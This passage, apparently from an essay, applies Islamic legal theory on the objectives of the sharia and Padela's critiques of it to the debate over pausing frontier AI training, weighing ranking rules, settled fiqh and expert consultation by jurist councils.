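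Islamic Law Blog's *Is Islamic Purposivism (maqāṣid al-sharīʿa) a Thinly-Disguised Form of Utilitarianism?* (2019) describes how al-Shatibi, in the fourteenth century, attacked earlier theorists, including Fakhr al-Din al-Razi, for confusing what people find advantageous (manfaa) with a benefit that the law recognises (maslaha). He objected that an advantage is always relative to someone and so can never justify a universal rule. A faster chatbot, for example, may be an advantage to the company that sells it and a disadvantage to the translator it replaces.

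Padela traces much of the trouble to unstable definitions. One example is Kasule's definition of property, and another is a definition by a group of writers that includes intellectual property. An AI company could cite the second definition against a rival that copies its model, and a novelist could cite it against the same company for training the model on her books without permission. Padela argues that once writers look beyond scripture for their definitions, there is no limit to the number of possible versions of the theory.

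The charge is fair when an assessor chooses a definition or a rank because it supports his conclusion. It is less fair when applied to the dispute over the pause, which is mostly about facts and likelihoods. Two doctors who both want to cure a patient can disagree about which drug will work, and their disagreement doesn't show that the aim is empty.

Padela's medical case also counts against the strongest version of the charge, that the objectives can justify anything. Under three of the frameworks, he concluded that an expensive treatment had to continue, though many families would not want it and councils of jurists do not usually require it. If the objectives could justify anything, he could have reached the opposite conclusion just as easily. But this is only modest evidence, because he was testing other people's frameworks and had no stake in their success.

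An assessor can make self-deception harder by writing down his definitions and ranks first, then applying them to a case where he would prefer the opposite result. If he counts patients who die waiting for a cure as a reason against the pause, he should give such deaths the same weight when a drug company abandons a promising medicine because it would be unprofitable.

### Which replies narrow the disagreement

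Defenders of the objectives can reply that secular principles are no more precise. The best-known ones in medical ethics, by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, are respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Critics call these relativistic too. In the debate about the pause, one side would appeal to doing good and the other to avoiding harm, and they would be no closer to agreement. But Padela thinks the secular principles are better because they draw on more robust theories, while the maqasid frameworks lack limits and ways of balancing competing goods. He would rather teach doctors the legal maxims, which have such limits built in.

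Ranking rules are more useful because they eliminate weak arguments. Under them, a company cannot justify a serious danger to life by citing more convenient shopping or national prestige. But the strongest arguments for and against the pause are both based on protecting life, so ranking cannot settle which should prevail.

Scripture and settled rulings set firmer limits. *Actualization of Higher Purpose in Shariah* discusses whether a jurist may derive a ruling directly from the objectives or must always follow the established methods of legal theory. Padela favours the established methods. He wants every protected interest to come from the Qur'an, and he would use the objectives mainly to choose among options that fiqh already permits. Where no precedent exists, jurists could use both methods side by side. He cites the jurist Abdullah bin Bayyah, who holds that legal theory guarantees the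 correct use of the objectives.

For many uses of AI, this approach would end the argument quickly. A bank cannot use the preservation of property to defend an AI lender that charges interest, because most jurists regard the prohibition of interest as settled. The approach would help much less in deciding whether to pause AI, since no text forbids training a large model or temporarily stopping. The classical rule that a patient need not accept a treatment that may not work does not settle the question either. It suggests that a government need not develop uncertain cures by dangerous means, but a patient who declines treatment decides only for himself, while a government that pauses AI decides for every patient.

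Established fiqh would also limit how people argue about the pause. Padela warns that appeals to the objectives can multiply religious obligations. In legal theory, neglecting an obligation is a sin, and jurists require strong scriptural evidence before imposing one. Where qualified scholars disagree, no one can say conclusively that the other side is sinning. A preacher who supports the pause could therefore urge Muslims to campaign for it, but he should not tell them opposing it is a sin. The government could still ban frontier training by ordinary law.

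Most of the dispute concerns facts and likelihoods, so expert advice should narrow it more than any rule for ranking the objectives. In collective ijtihad, a group of jurists issues a joint ruling after hearing from specialists in other fields. The practice developed because individual jurists could no longer master every relevant subject. Padela (2022), in *Jurists, Physicians, & Other Experts in Dialog*, notes that jurists depend on others to describe the science and the clinical setting of a problem. Physicians also have gaps in their knowledge of Islamic bioethics. Only slightly more than half of the American Muslim physicians he surveyed read books on the subject, though they considered themselves familiar with it.

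Scholars disagree about how far the experts' role should extend. Stodolsky and Kholwadia (2021), in *Jurisprudential Framework for Cooperation between Muslim Jurists and Physicians*, want clear boundaries between the two roles, because fiqh interprets revelation and medicine relies on observation. Auda counts people from any discipline as Islamic scholars if revelation guides their work, but weighs their opinions by their expertise. An engineer would tell the jurists how a model behaves and leave the ruling to them under the first view, but could help write it under Auda's.

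The narrower role is safer in the case of AI, partly because many of the best-informed engineers work for the companies that a pause would stop. But the boundary is hard to keep. In the debate about brain death, some councils deferred to doctors on when a patient is dead, although the answer depends on more than medical facts. An engineer who tells a council that a system is "safe enough" has also decided how much danger people should accept. The jurists should instead ask her how often the system failed, under what conditions, and how many people a failure could harm.

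A council considering the pause could ask several groups of specialists, some with no financial interest in AI, to estimate the probability of catastrophe with and without a pause. Inspectors could explain what they could detect, and doctors could estimate how many patients the delay would affect. The specialists would probably still disagree about the risk of extinction, but they might agree more about whether a government can hide a large data centre, and that may be enough to decide which brief is better.

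The jurists would also need to meet before governments settled on a proposal. Padela observes that ethical advice at the bedside helps people choose among existing treatments but rarely creates new ones. A council asked only whether to stop or continue would likewise be choosing between existing options. If it met earlier, it could suggest letting training continue in steps, with developers allowed to train a larger model only after showing independent testers that they could control the previous one.
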